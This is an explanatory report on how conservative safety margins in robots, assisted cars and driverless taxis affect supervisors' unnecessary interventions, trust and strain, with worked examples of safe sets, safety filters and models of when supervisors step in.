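# How conservative safety margins affect trust and unnecessary interventions in supervised autonomous systems

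## Supervised machines, safety margins and unnecessary interventions

A supervised autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task by itself while a person, the supervisor, watches it and stays ready to intervene. Delivery robots, cars with driver assistance and driverless taxis all work this way to some degree. One supervisor can look after many machines only if most of them need no attention most of the time. An unnecessary intervention takes the supervisor's attention away from the other machines and often slows down the machine involved.

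How often supervisors intervene unnecessarily depends partly on the machine's safety margin, which is the extra distance, time or caution it keeps beyond what avoiding harm strictly requires. A robot that swerves at the last moment may frighten the person watching it even if it is safe. A wider margin avoids this, but people lose patience with a robot that creeps around every obstacle.

### Three forms of supervision

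McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, built a simulation in which one person supervises several mobile robots. Robotic vehicles drive back and forth across a screen with ten obstacles on it. On each approach, a vehicle has an 80% chance of detecting the obstacle and steering round it. Otherwise it drives on, and the supervisor has to remove the obstacle before the vehicle hits it. The screen doesn't show which obstacles a vehicle has detected, so the supervisor has to infer this from how the vehicles move, while watching several at once.

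A driver using assisted driving supervises a single machine while riding in it. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) studies a Porsche function that controls the car's speed and leaves the steering to the driver. It slows down for curves and roundabouts, keeps to the speed limit and follows the car in front. It does not react to red lights or to traffic that has right of way, so the driver has to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. A driver who watches that closely will also notice small differences between the car's driving and their own.

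Operators of driverless taxis keep a remote team on call. Waymo, which runs such taxis in several US cities, had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles on 17 February 2026, or roughly one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet has since grown, and a recall later that year covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo's agents give advice when a car requests it, rather than watching the cars continuously, and the driving software can use or reject that advice.

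Calling remote staff "supervisors" stretches the word, and companies give these staff different amounts of control. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, was one of seven companies that answered questions from US senator Edward Markey about remote staff. Its specialists can only give information or advice. Tesla's letter describes operators who may, as a last resort, briefly drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Remote staff are still relevant here because a car's caution helps determine how much work reaches them.

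### What "cautious" can mean

One robot and one box are enough to make the idea of a margin exact. The vehicles that McPherson and colleagues simulated travel 3 units of distance per unit of time and can turn by at most 1 radian in that time, so their tightest turn follows a circle of radius *r* = 3. Suppose that such a robot drives straight at the centre of a round box with radius *R* = 1. A full turn just clears the box if the robot begins it at a distance of

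*d* = √(*R*² + 2*rR*)

from the centre, which comes to about 2.65 units. A robot that turns exactly there avoids the box and has no margin at all. Its engineers could make it more cautious in several ways:

- It can turn earlier. If the robot plans as though it could turn at only three quarters of its real rate, it begins the turn at 3 units and clears the box by about a quarter of a unit.
- It can pass wider. The "conservative" setting in the simulation doubled the effective size of each obstacle. Here that moves the start of the turn out to 4 units and leaves a gap of a whole unit.
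- It can move slower. At half speed the tightest circle shrinks to a radius of 1.5, and a turn begun at 2 units would be enough. A slow robot that still turns at 2.65 units has room to spare.
- It can stop in front of the box and wait.
- It can stop and send a person a request for help.

All of these count as caution, but they look different to someone watching and have different drawbacks. Passing wide lengthens the route and shows early on that the robot has detected the box. Slowing down delays the robot while it still points at the box, so it may reassure the supervisor much less. Asking for help shifts part of the burden to a person. When people in a study like or dislike a "conservative" machine, the finding applies to the kind of caution the researchers varied and may not carry over to the others.

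Engineers often set the safety margin by calculating the states in which the machine can still avoid harm. The supervisor makes a rougher judgement by eye, which may not match the calculation.

### Four outcomes

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the machine needed help and whether the supervisor stepped in. They are shown here for the robot and the box.

| | The robot needed help | The robot did not need help |
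|---|---|---|
| **The supervisor steps in** | Needed intervention: the robot has not detected the box, and the supervisor removes it in time | False-positive intervention: the robot has detected the box and would have steered round it, but the supervisor removes it anyway |
| **The supervisor does not step in** | Missed intervention: the robot has not detected the box and hits it | Correct restraint: the robot steers round the box by itself |

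A supervisor who never wants to see a collision will accept some false positives, and how many depends on the penalty for each kind of error. In the simulation, removing an obstacle loses half as many points as a crash. Considering only those two penalties, the supervisor should intervene only when a crash seems more likely than not. Before the vehicle's movement gives any clue, the chance that it has missed the obstacle is one in five, so the supervisor should wait. The chance rises as the vehicle approaches without turning. If vehicles normally turn very late, one that has detected the obstacle looks the same as one that has not until there is hardly any time left to act, and a nervous supervisor will intervene sooner.

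Outside a game, a crash is much worse relative to a needless intervention. If it were a hundred times as bad, intervening would be worthwhile once the probability of a crash reached about 1%, so a sensible supervisor would produce many false positives. The number of false positives in an experiment therefore depends on its scoring rules as well as the machine's safety margin. A false positive need not be a sign of carelessness, since the supervisor has often acted reasonably on the limited information available from the machine's movement.

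### Three kinds of unnecessary intervention

The table covers only judgements about danger, but people also intervene for other reasons. In the broad sense, an unnecessary intervention is any human action on the machine that neither safety nor the task required. There are three kinds.

A false-positive intervention occurs when the supervisor steps in to prevent a danger that the machine had already detected and would have avoided. McPherson and colleagues counted one whenever a participant removed an obstacle that every nearby robot had detected, which they could do because the simulation recorded what each robot had detected. It is much harder to establish what a car on a real road would have done if the driver had not intervened.

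A preference override is an intervention by a supervisor who dislikes the system's behaviour, for example because it is too slow, but does not think it dangerous. Schwager and colleagues describe a car that slowed well below the legal limit on a winding road. The driver pressed the gas pedal in the second curve, handed control back after it, and gave a personal preference for a higher speed as the reason. Across the 17 drivers in the study, preference accounted for 53.7% of interventions, with each driver weighted equally. Most of the others were more plausibly necessary, because the driver was braking for a red light, which the function was not built to handle, or correcting a sensor or map error.

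The 53.7% figure should be interpreted with care because the category is broad. It includes drivers who raised the set speed slightly above the legal limit on a straight road, who were disagreeing with the law as much as with the car's caution. It also includes drivers who wanted the car to go slower. About a fifth of the preference adjustments around curves, turns and roundabouts were requests for a lower speed at a turn. Some of those drivers may have felt unsafe, in which case their interventions were closer to false positives. The researchers had each driver record a spoken reason after every intervention, because a pedal press looks much the same in the vehicle data whatever the motive.

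In a needless request, the machine stops or asks for human help in a situation that it could have handled safely. Motional's letter to Markey describes a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, comes to a safe stop, and sends the remote agent an account of the situation with a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another. Many such requests are surely worth making. But Waymo's letter states that its cars may contact an agent "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed", and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent has answered.

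Waymo presents requests that lapse within seconds as useful redundancy, and it may be right. They might demand almost nothing of an agent, or they might break the agent's concentration many times an hour. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot tell which. Remote agents can also give wrong answers. The report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

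The three kinds of intervention need separate counts because a wider margin can reduce some and increase others, which could leave the total unchanged. If the robot stays farther from the box, the supervisor has less reason for alarm, so false positives should fall. A car with the same caution takes curves more slowly, and more drivers press the gas pedal. A taxi that requires a large gap on both sides will find more streets too narrow and send more requests to the remote team.

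### Trust, reliance, strain and perceived performance

Unnecessary interventions matter partly for what they do to the supervisor. Four terms describe the effects:

- Trust is the supervisor's belief that the machine will do its task safely, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire.
- Reliance is what the supervisor actually does, such as leaving the machine alone.
- Operator strain is the mental effort and load of supervising, which researchers measure by questionnaire, by physiology or indirectly by counting interventions.
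- Perceived performance is the supervisor's own rating of how well the machine does its job, which can differ from a count of completed trips and collisions.

Trust and reliance are different. A driver may trust a car completely and still override it because it is slow, and a supervisor with nine other robots to watch may leave one alone without trusting it much. Studies do not always measure them separately. McPherson and colleagues asked about trust in a questionnaire, but they also treated false positives as a sign of low trust and used the number of interventions as a proxy for mental strain. A margin that reduces false positives would then count as improving both trust and strain almost by definition. Separate evidence is needed to show that supervisors trust the machine more or feel less tired.

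### Wide or matched

Engineers can keep a machine from alarming its supervisor by giving it a safety margin wide enough to satisfy nearly anybody, or by trying to match the margin to what the particular supervisor expects. They estimate this fitted margin from that person's past interventions or corrections. McPherson and colleagues hypothesised that, compared with generic caution, fitting the robots' behaviour to the supervisor reduces false positives and strain and so raises trust and team performance, and that people prefer it.

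The question is whether a wide margin or one that matches the supervisor's expectation is better for the supervisor. A wide margin is simple and requires no knowledge of the person, but it slows the work for everyone, including supervisors who would have been comfortable with less. A fitted margin requires data from each supervisor. It also reflects that person's mistakes about the machine, which is dangerous if they overestimate how sharply it can turn or brake.

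## How a safety margin changes what a machine does

Engineers calculate safety from a machine's whole state because distance alone is a poor guide to danger. A robot half a metre from a box is safe if it is driving away, while one three metres away and heading towards it at full speed may already be unable to avoid a crash. For the vehicles that McPherson and colleagues simulated, a state is a position and a heading. For faster or heavier machines, it also includes speed and other quantities.

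### From the obstacle to the safe set

The calculation divides the possible states as follows:

- The keep-out set contains the states that the machine must never enter. For the robot and the box, these are all the positions in which the two overlap.
- The backward-reachable set contains the states from which a collision can no longer be ruled out, however well the machine steers. It includes the keep-out set and a region around it, mostly on the side from which the robot is approaching.
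- The safe set is everything that remains. From any state in it, the machine can still be sure of staying out of the keep-out set.

In the earlier example, the box has a radius of 1 and the robot's tightest turn follows a circle of radius 3. When the robot is heading for the centre of the box, the backward-reachable set extends to about 2.65 units from that centre. A robot in the same place but facing the other way is in the safe set.

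This guarantee covers only obstacles the robot has detected. In the simulation by McPherson and colleagues, a vehicle that detects an obstacle adds it to the keep-out set, which also changes the safe set, but neither set accounts for undetected obstacles.

### The value function

Engineers can describe all of these sets with one function. They begin with a function *l*(*x*) that is positive outside the keep-out set and negative inside it, such as the distance from the robot to the edge of the box. The value function is then

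*V*(*x*) = max over all ways of steering of [ min over all future times of *l* ].

*V*(*x*) is the smallest gap that will separate the robot from the box if the robot starts in state *x* and steers as well as it can. The safe set consists of the states where *V* is positive or zero. If wind or a slippery floor can disturb the robot, the engineers also assume the worst disturbance within limits they choose.

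For a robot heading straight for the centre of the box from a distance *d*, *V* = √(*d*² + 9) − 4. *V* is 1 at 4 units, zero at 2.65 units and about −0.39 at 2 units. At 2 units, the robot is still one unit from the edge of the box but can no longer avoid hitting it.

Most machines have no such formula, so a computer has to find *V* numerically. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule that the value of a state is the smaller of the present gap and the best value the machine can reach at the next step. The computer applies this rule to a grid of states until the values stop changing.

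### Acting only at the boundary

Once engineers have *V*, they can build a minimally invasive controller, which some engineers call "least-restrictive" or "last-resort". While *V* is above zero, the robot can follow any plan. When *V* reaches zero, the controller takes over and steers in the way that best prevents *V* from falling further. This is the simplest kind of safety filter, a controller that corrects the planned action only when it threatens safety.

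The restriction to the boundary matters because, according to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), controllers derived directly from *V* are too cautious, since they do not allow *V* to decrease. A robot under such a controller could hardly approach anything. The minimally invasive version lets the robot move freely until it reaches the boundary, then intervenes at full strength. By then, the robot may have long since left the rougher safe set that the supervisor uses to judge danger.

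Controllers cannot act exactly at the boundary, because they update their commands at intervals. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, simulated a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second among four round obstacles, with a planner designed to ignore them. Between updates, which came every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, the robot travelled 3 to 12 centimetres, far enough to cross from the safe set into the backward-reachable set before the filter could respond. When the filter acted at *V* = 0, only 5 to 11 runs in 100 avoided a collision.

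Engineers often deal with this by triggering the filter slightly earlier, at a value they find by trial and error, which may be more cautious than necessary. Borquez instead calculated which states could lead into the backward-reachable set within one update, assuming the worst steering and disturbance, and triggered the filter there. The number of safe runs rose to 67 at the shortest interval and to between 82 and 86 at the longer ones. Borquez suggests that longer intervals did better because the worst-case assumption then adds more protection than the delay requires.

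Avoiding harm therefore requires some early action, and only action earlier than that counts as a safety margin. The exact dividing line is hard to find. Borquez offers a proof that the earlier trigger keeps the robot safe, yet at least 14 in 100 runs ended in a collision at every interval. Borquez acknowledges that the method gives no guarantee, since it still relies on a value function that assumes continuous control.

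### Three ways to widen the margin

Besides enlarging the obstacles, McPherson and colleagues used or proposed two other ways of making a robot act sooner. They calculated safe sets for robots with weaker steering than the real ones, which pushed the boundary farther from the obstacle. They also proposed triggering the controller at a level of *V* above zero, chosen from a supervisor's past interventions. Applied to the robot heading for the centre of the box, the three methods give these results:

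| Method | Turn begins at | Gap left by the hardest turn |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 2.65 units | 0 |
| Double the radius of the box | 4.00 units | 1.00 unit |
| Assume half the real turning rate | 3.61 units | 0.69 units |
| Act at *V* = 0.5 | 3.35 units | 0.50 units |

The methods differ when the robot isn't heading straight for the box, although the table makes them look interchangeable. Suppose the robot's path would miss the box by half a unit. A robot that only assumes weak steering drives straight past, because it doesn't need to steer. A robot that treats the box as twice its real size has to swing out until the gap is a whole unit. Assuming weak steering mainly changes when the robot reacts to a collision course, while enlarging the obstacle also changes how close the robot passes.

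Acting at a higher level of *V* often has the same effect as enlarging the obstacle. If *l* measures distance, subtracting half a unit from *l* subtracts half a unit from *V* everywhere, so acting at *V* = 0.5 is the same as adding half a unit all round the box. Engineers can change the level without recalculating *V*, but changing the assumed steering requires a new calculation or a set of value functions prepared in advance.

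### A braking example

Braking shows how differently these margins behave as speed changes. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a study. A robot travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of

*d* = *v t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

to stop, where *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the rate of braking. Separation distances around industrial robots rest on a similar sum. Suppose that the delay is 0.25 seconds and that the robot can really brake at 2 m/s². A cautious engineer might assume only 1 m/s², and might then add a fixed buffer of 0.5 metres.

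| Speed | Real braking, 2 m/s² | Assumed braking, 1 m/s² | Assumed braking and 0.5 m buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.75 m | 1.25 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.5 m | 2.5 m | 3.0 m |
| 4 m/s | 5.0 m | 9.0 m | 9.5 m |

At 2 m/s, the two precautions together double the distance at which the robot reacts, from 1.5 to 3.0 metres. The buffer adds half a metre at every speed, while assuming weak brakes adds a quarter of a metre at walking pace and 4 metres at 4 m/s. An engineer who wants a robot to look less alarming close to people will therefore get more from the buffer at low speed and from assuming weak brakes at high speed.

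With the same safety margin, what the supervisor sees also depends on how hard the robot brakes. A robot that reacts 3.0 metres from an obstacle can brake at its full 2 m/s² and stop 1.5 metres short, or brake gently at 1 m/s² and stop half a metre away.

### Three families of safety filter

The minimally invasive controller needs the whole value function, which can take a great deal of computation. Engineers have developed other filters that need less computation beforehand, but each can be too cautious, for reasons that differ between filters.

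Filters built on reachability, like the one described so far, do nearly all their computation in advance and only have to look up a value while the machine runs. Borquez's robot had three state variables, and its grid contained about 5.1 million points. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. The method gives, at least approximately, the largest possible safe set, so the excess caution comes mainly from the assumptions. If engineers allow for strong gusts, the robot keeps the distance those gusts would require even on a calm day.

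A control barrier function is a simpler substitute for *V*. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) that is positive or zero in the states they want to allow, and the filter makes the smallest change to the planned action that satisfies

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) *h*(present state),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, the robot may use up at most a fifth of its remaining margin in one step. It can approach an obstacle but has to do so more and more slowly, and the filter may correct a fast approach while the robot is still far away. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, point out that such a function generally protects only part of the true safe set, and that a valid one is hard to construct for complicated machines. The robot then keeps out of some states that are in fact safe. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control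 Barrier Functions* (2025) identifies another source of excess caution, which is that some methods approximate the safe set with a smooth shape.

At each step, a predictive safety filter looks for a backup plan rather than calculating a large safe set. The plan must begin with the desired action and bring the machine, within a fixed number of steps, to a state known to be safe, such as standing still. If the filter finds such a plan, it lets the action through. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change to the action that allows a backup plan. Looking only a short time ahead makes the filter too cautious. If a robot brakes at 2 m/s² and the filter looks 0.8 seconds ahead, it can never let the robot travel faster than 1.6 m/s, even on an empty road, because the robot could not stop in time. Engineers who are unsure of their model also tighten the limits the plan must respect, which adds to the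 margin.

Some filters save computing time by simulating only one fixed backup manoeuvre. If that manoeuvre is braking, the filter will reject an action that leaves the machine unable to stop in time, even if it could easily swerve to safety. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such designs by the set of states in which each filter stays inactive. The size of this set is a useful measure of caution because a filter with a smaller set corrects the machine in more situations.

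### Reducing needless corrections

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 describe methods meant to make filters correct the machine less often or less harshly. These corrections are changes the filter makes to the machine's plan, so having fewer of them doesn't necessarily mean a supervisor will intervene less often.

A small correction now can prevent a larger one later. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone flying past two spherical obstacles. An ordinary barrier filter makes the smallest correction at each step, which can let the drone fly into positions where it needs much larger ones. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate the total correction still to come, and used the estimate to make the filter act earlier when that total was high. Over 100 starting states unseen during training,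 the average total correction fell by 49.5%. A predictive filter reduced it by 58.2%, but took about 25 milliseconds per step, compared with 3.3 for the new filter and 0.3 for the ordinary one.

In one of these flights, the smallest gap grew from 6 to 22 centimetres while the total correction fell by 57%. A machine that starts turning early enough can keep a wider gap without more correction. However, the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the reduction may be smaller in other settings.

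Another approach is to keep the filter from interfering when it isn't needed. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (Smaili and Berkane, 2025) presents a barrier filter that stays inactive until an obstacle comes within sensing range and then takes effect gradually. Smaili and Berkane tested it in numerical simulations. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) blend the machine's chosen action with a safe one and increase the safe share as the risk rises. They tested this method in simulations and on a physical cart that balances a pole.

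Engineers also don't always have to plan for the worst conditions. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained one value function that takes the road's friction, the shape of its boundary and the size of possible disturbances as inputs. They ran it on a full-scale car near the limit of its grip. Lap times varied by only 3.1% across three versions of the safety calculation, so the protection slowed the car only slightly in that setting. An autonomous racing controller drove the car, and lap times don't measure whether a passenger would have felt safe.

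A filter that hardly ever acts can look good on correction rate alone, even if the machine crashes more often, while one that acts constantly can look good on collision rate alone. *ConDR* (2026), which learns a deliberately cautious value function, therefore reports both the collision rate and the fraction of corrections, using 400 simulated starting states for each training run.

Oh and colleagues put 83 participants in a racing simulator and compared unassisted driving, a filter that overrides the driver at the last moment, and a filter that makes the smallest sufficient change to the driver's steering and pedals. The two filters used the same learned value function, so they differed only in how they acted on it. Compared with the last-moment filter, the gentler one improved drivers' comfort, satisfaction and sense of control, and was at least as good at preventing failures. But it also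 acts earlier, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of a smooth correction from the benefit of an early one.

*Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (2025) also describes a study in which people guided a simulated robot through a maze with and without assistance. That comparison cannot show how wide a margin people want. In both of these studies, the participants steered and the filter corrected them. A supervisor instead watches the machine correct itself, and may welcome an early turn as much for the information it gives as for its smoothness.

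### What excess width costs

On open ground, a wide margin adds little to the length of a trip. Suppose a robot starts 10 units before the centre of the box and has to reach a point 10 units beyond it. If we ignore its turning limit, the shortest path round the box is 20.1 units long. Doubling the radius of the box makes it 20.4. The extra distance caused by the box is four times as long, but the whole trip is only about 1.5% longer. The difference would be more noticeable with many obstacles in a row.

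A safety margin slows a machine more where its sensors have a short view. If shelves hide everything more than 1.5 metres ahead of the robot in the braking example, it can travel at 2 m/s with its real braking and no buffer, and still stop in time. If it is programmed for weak brakes and keeps the half-metre buffer, it has to slow to about 1.2 m/s. That is roughly 40% slower along the whole aisle, whether or not anything is there.

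Small increases in a robot's safety margin may make its route only slightly worse, but a further increase can suddenly prevent it from finishing the job. A robot half a metre wide can pass through a 0.9-metre doorway with 0.2 metres to spare on each side. If its margin is 0.3 metres on each side, it needs 1.1 metres, so it has no permitted path through the doorway and stops in front of it. The safety filter is working correctly, since a stationary robot hits nothing, but the robot may be able to continue only by asking a person for help.

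A robot can also halt even when a permitted route to its goal exists. Smaili and Berkane cite several analyses which found that barrier filters can create unwanted resting points short of the goal. If a box stands exactly between the robot and its destination and the plan is to drive straight ahead, the filter cancels that motion without adding a sideways one. Some of these resting points are stable, so a small push does not free the robot. A narrower margin would not necessarily help. The robot needs a planner that searches for a way around the obstacle.

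Engineers can handle the doorway by treating part of the margin as a preference. Schoellig and colleagues describe soft constraints, which let a machine break a limit temporarily but add a penalty to its calculation when it does. In suitable problems, a large enough penalty ensures that the machine breaks the limit only when it has no other option. Engineers could apply this to the buffer and keep the ban on collisions absolute. The robot would then stay 0.3 metres from everything else and reduce the gap to 0.2 metres at the door. A supervisor used to the larger gap may still find the smaller one alarming.

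## How a supervisor decides to step in

A person watching a robot approach a box has a rough idea of where it should turn, and steps in if it goes past that point, without calculating *V*. McPherson and colleagues modeled this by having the supervisor act like a safety filter with their own boundary. In a rival model, developed for drivers, distrust builds up over time until the driver takes control. The two models lead to different predictions about what happens when a machine is very cautious.

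### A safe set in the supervisor's head

Research in cognitive science suggests that people predict how physical scenes will unfold by running a rough, noisy simulation in their minds. McPherson and colleagues suppose that supervisors do this with robots too. They do not claim to describe exactly how people think, and want only a model that predicts interventions well enough to improve the robots. Their "noisy idealized supervisor" has four parts:

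- An internal model of the robot's dynamics, *f*_S, which is the supervisor's idea of how the robot moves and how sharply it can turn. It may be wrong.
- An internal value function, *V*_S. It has the same definition as *V*, with the supervisor's beliefs in place of the real dynamics, so it is the smallest gap that the supervisor thinks the robot can still keep.
- A personal margin, μ. The supervisor steps in when *V*_S falls to μ, without waiting for it to reach zero.
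- Random noise, *w*, which has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ and takes a new value at each judgement. It covers errors of observation and variations in reaction time.

The supervisor steps in when *V*_S(*x*) ≤ μ + *w*. Ignoring the noise *w*, a false positive can occur wherever *V*_S(*x*) ≤ μ but *V*(*x*) > 0. In those states the supervisor thinks the robot is in danger, but the robot can still avoid the obstacle and will if it has detected it.

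The robot and the box show how large this region can be. The robot's tightest turn follows a circle of radius 3. Suppose the supervisor believes the radius is 6 and has a personal margin of 0.5. For a robot heading for the centre of the box from a distance *d*, *V*_S = √(*d*² + 36) − 7, which falls to that margin at 4.5 units. The true value there is about 1.4, so the robot still has room to pass. A robot without a safety margin keeps going until it is 2.65 units from the centre, then turns. If it has detected the box, any intervention in the 1.85 units between those points is a false positive.

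Noise makes matters worse. If σ is 0.25, about two-thirds of this supervisor's judgements put the boundary somewhere between 4.1 and 4.9 units. A robot that turns at exactly 4.5 units will therefore still alarm the supervisor about half the time. McPherson and colleagues point out that the robot can turn earlier to allow for this, and that acting at μ + 2σ should avoid more than 97% of such interventions. The distances add up as follows:

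| What the robot allows for | Turn begins at |
|---|---|
| Only its real turning ability | 2.65 units |
| The supervisor's wrong belief about turning | 3.61 units |
| The belief and the personal margin | 4.50 units |
| The belief, the margin and the noise | 5.29 units |

This supervisor is reassured nearly every time only if the robot turns at twice the distance safety requires. The supervisor's inconsistency accounts for 0.8 units of the extra distance, a little less than the wrong belief or the personal margin.

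Interventions on a single kind of approach don't show whether a supervisor is acting on a belief about how the robot turns or on the margin they want. A supervisor who knew the robot's turning circle exactly and wanted a gap of 1.4 units would also step in at 4.5 units. The difference matters because practice at the controls might correct a wrong belief about turning but would not change how much room a person wants. McPherson and colleagues try to estimate both from a person's interventions across many approaches.

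They also assume that the supervisor is conservative, meaning that *V*(*x*) ≤ 0 implies *V*_S(*x*) ≤ μ. Whenever the robot can no longer save itself, the supervisor has already judged it unsafe. This rules out a supervisor who overestimates the robot. For example, someone who believes the turning circle has a radius of only 1.5, with the same margin of 0.5, steps in at 2.60 units, slightly too late for any turn to save the robot. In the simulation, that supervisor could still remove the box, but a driver who grabs the wheel can't remove the obstacle.

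### Distrust that builds up

A driver's decision to take over from an automated car often has no single moment of danger behind it. Kamaraj and Lee proposed a model for such cases in 2022, and Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, set it out in full and fitted it to takeovers in a driving simulator. The driver sits in an automated car that is following another car, and compares its driving with their own. Each difference counts as evidence against the automation. Once the total passes a threshold, the driver takes over. While the automation is driving, the total changes at each step by the rule

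*E*(*t*) = *E*(*t* − 1) + *d* · *U*(*t*) + α · ε(*t*).

*E* is the accumulated evidence. It starts at *E*(0), which is higher for a driver who distrusts automation from the outset. The drift rate *d* (no longer a distance here) sets how fast this driver accumulates evidence, and α · ε is a small amount of random noise. *U* measures how different the car's driving is from the driver's:

*U* = *w*₁ · (difference in spacing) + *w*₂ · (difference in relative speed) + *w*₃ · (lateness).

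Each term and each weight ranges from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. The spacing term compares the car's distance from the vehicle in front with the distance the driver would keep. The speed term does the same for relative speed. Lateness is how much the remaining travel time, at the car's present speed, exceeds the time the driver has.

Without noise, the arithmetic is simple. Take a drift rate of 1, a starting value of zero, a threshold of 50 and steps of 0.1 seconds. A constant difference of 0.5 adds half a point at each step, so the driver takes over after 100 steps, or 10 seconds. A difference of 0.25 takes 20 seconds. In general, the time to takeover in seconds is

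*T* = 0.1 × (threshold − *E*(0)) / (*d* · *U*).

If the driver starts at 10 instead of zero, the larger difference leads to a takeover after 8 seconds.

When the starting value is zero, doubling both the drift rate and the threshold leaves *T* unchanged. Takeover times alone therefore can't easily distinguish a driver who is quick to object but very tolerant from one who is slow to object but impatient. In Zhong and colleagues' fitted values, higher drift rates went with higher thresholds. They interpreted this as a relationship between two traits, but the trade-off in the equation could also produce it.

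The model also doesn't let past evidence fade. *U* is never negative, so apart from noise the evidence can only grow. With the values above, a difference of 0.01 would lead to a takeover after 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes. Under the model, nearly every driver would eventually take over from nearly every car on a long enough trip, which is hard to believe. The simulator drives lasted about three minutes each, too short to test whether a long stretch of agreeable driving makes a driver less inclined to take over.

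### Too narrow and too wide

The accumulation model uses only the size of the difference in spacing, because its equation squares the difference and then takes the root. If a driver likes to stay 30 metres behind the car in front, an automated car that stays at 20 metres and one that stays at 40 metres add evidence at the same rate. The idealized supervisor, by contrast, reacts only when the gap looks too small, so the car at 40 metres would never trigger an intervention, however long it kept that gap.

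Lateness gives the driver a further reason to take over from the cautious car. Suppose that spacing and lateness each have a weight of one half and that both cars score 0.5 for spacing. Only the cautious car is behind schedule, so it scores 0.5 for lateness and the close one scores 0. *U* is then 0.5 for the cautious car and 0.25 for the close one. With the drift rate and threshold used above, the driver takes over from the cautious car after 10 seconds and from the close one after 20.

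| How the machine behaves | Idealized supervisor | Accumulating distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Comes much too close for a moment | Steps in at once | Usually does not step in, because the moment is short |
| Stays slightly closer than the person would, but outside the personal margin | Does not step in | Steps in eventually |
| Stays much farther away than the person would | Does not step in | Steps in eventually, and sooner if it is also late |
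| Drives as the person would and arrives on time | Does not step in, apart from noise | Does not step in, apart from noise |

The disagreement between the models affects how an engineer would set the margin. An engineer who relied only on the idealized supervisor could keep widening the margin until the interventions stopped, because a wide margin has no drawback in that model. In the accumulation model, widening reduces takeovers only until the car's margin matches the driver's, and widening it further makes them more frequent again.

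Each model suits the task it was built for. In the robot simulation, the supervisor could intervene only by removing an obstacle, which lost points, so there was little opportunity to act on impatience. Drivers in the simulator had a deadline and could take control whenever they liked. The idealized supervisor models false positives, while the accumulation model also covers preference overrides, such as when a driver in the study by Schwager and colleagues pressed the gas pedal on a winding road. Calling everything in the running total "distrust" is a little misleading, since a driver may object to a car's slowness without doubting its safety.

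Neither model is convincing across the whole range. A driver two metres from a lorry's bumper does not wait for evidence to accumulate, and a supervisor does get tired of a robot that moves too slowly. People probably react quickly when a machine comes too close and slowly when it is too cautious, so describing their behaviour would take some combination of the two models.

### Why an early turn helps the supervisor

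In the robot simulation, the supervisor has only a robot's movement to show whether it has detected an obstacle. A robot that has missed one, as happens 20% of the time, never turns. Let *q* be the share of robots that would have turned by now if they had detected it. If the robot has not turned, the probability that it has missed the obstacle is

*P* = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − *q*)).

The two values of *q* here are invented. If 90% of the robots that detected the obstacle would have turned by now, *P* is 71%. If only 50% would have turned, *P* is 33%. Under the simulation's scoring, stepping in is better than waiting only when *P* is above 50%, so the supervisor should step in when *q* is 90% and wait when it is 50%. The two choices score equally when *q* is 75%.

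This information is useful only if the supervisor gets it in time to act. Suppose the supervisor needs 0.5 units of time to react and remove the box. The robot travels 1.5 units of distance in that time and hits the box when it is 1 unit from the box's centre, so the supervisor must decide by the time the robot is 2.5 units from the centre. If robots normally turn at 2.65 units, the supervisor has 0.05 units of time to see whether this one has turned. If they turn at 4 units, as they do when the engineers double the size of the obstacle, the supervisor has 0.5 units of time.

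McPherson and colleagues prove that an idealized supervisor without noise would make no false positives if every robot that detects an obstacle began its avoidance turn at the supervisor's own boundary. In this extreme case, *q* is 100% at the boundary, so a robot that crosses it must have missed the obstacle. The proof depends on the robots knowing the boundary exactly, but they can only estimate it.

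The more reliable the robots are, the more consistent their turn timing must be for a late turn to indicate a missed obstacle. If robots missed only 1% of obstacles and 90% of the others had turned by now, a robot that hadn't turned would have only a 9% chance of having missed the obstacle. For *P* to reach 50%, about 99% of the robots that had detected the obstacle would have to have turned. In a fleet that rarely fails, most of the robots that worry a supervisor by turning late have therefore detected the obstacle.

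Supervisors can decide more easily whether to step in when robots that have detected the obstacle move visibly differently from robots that have not. A wide margin usually creates this difference, because the robot has to turn early to pass wide. Other forms of caution may not create it. For example, a robot that moves at the same low speed whether or not it has detected the obstacle gives the supervisor more time, but no way to tell whether it has detected it. An early, gentle turn that passes quite close to the obstacle could be more useful than a slow approach with a large buffer.

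### How closely the supervisor watches

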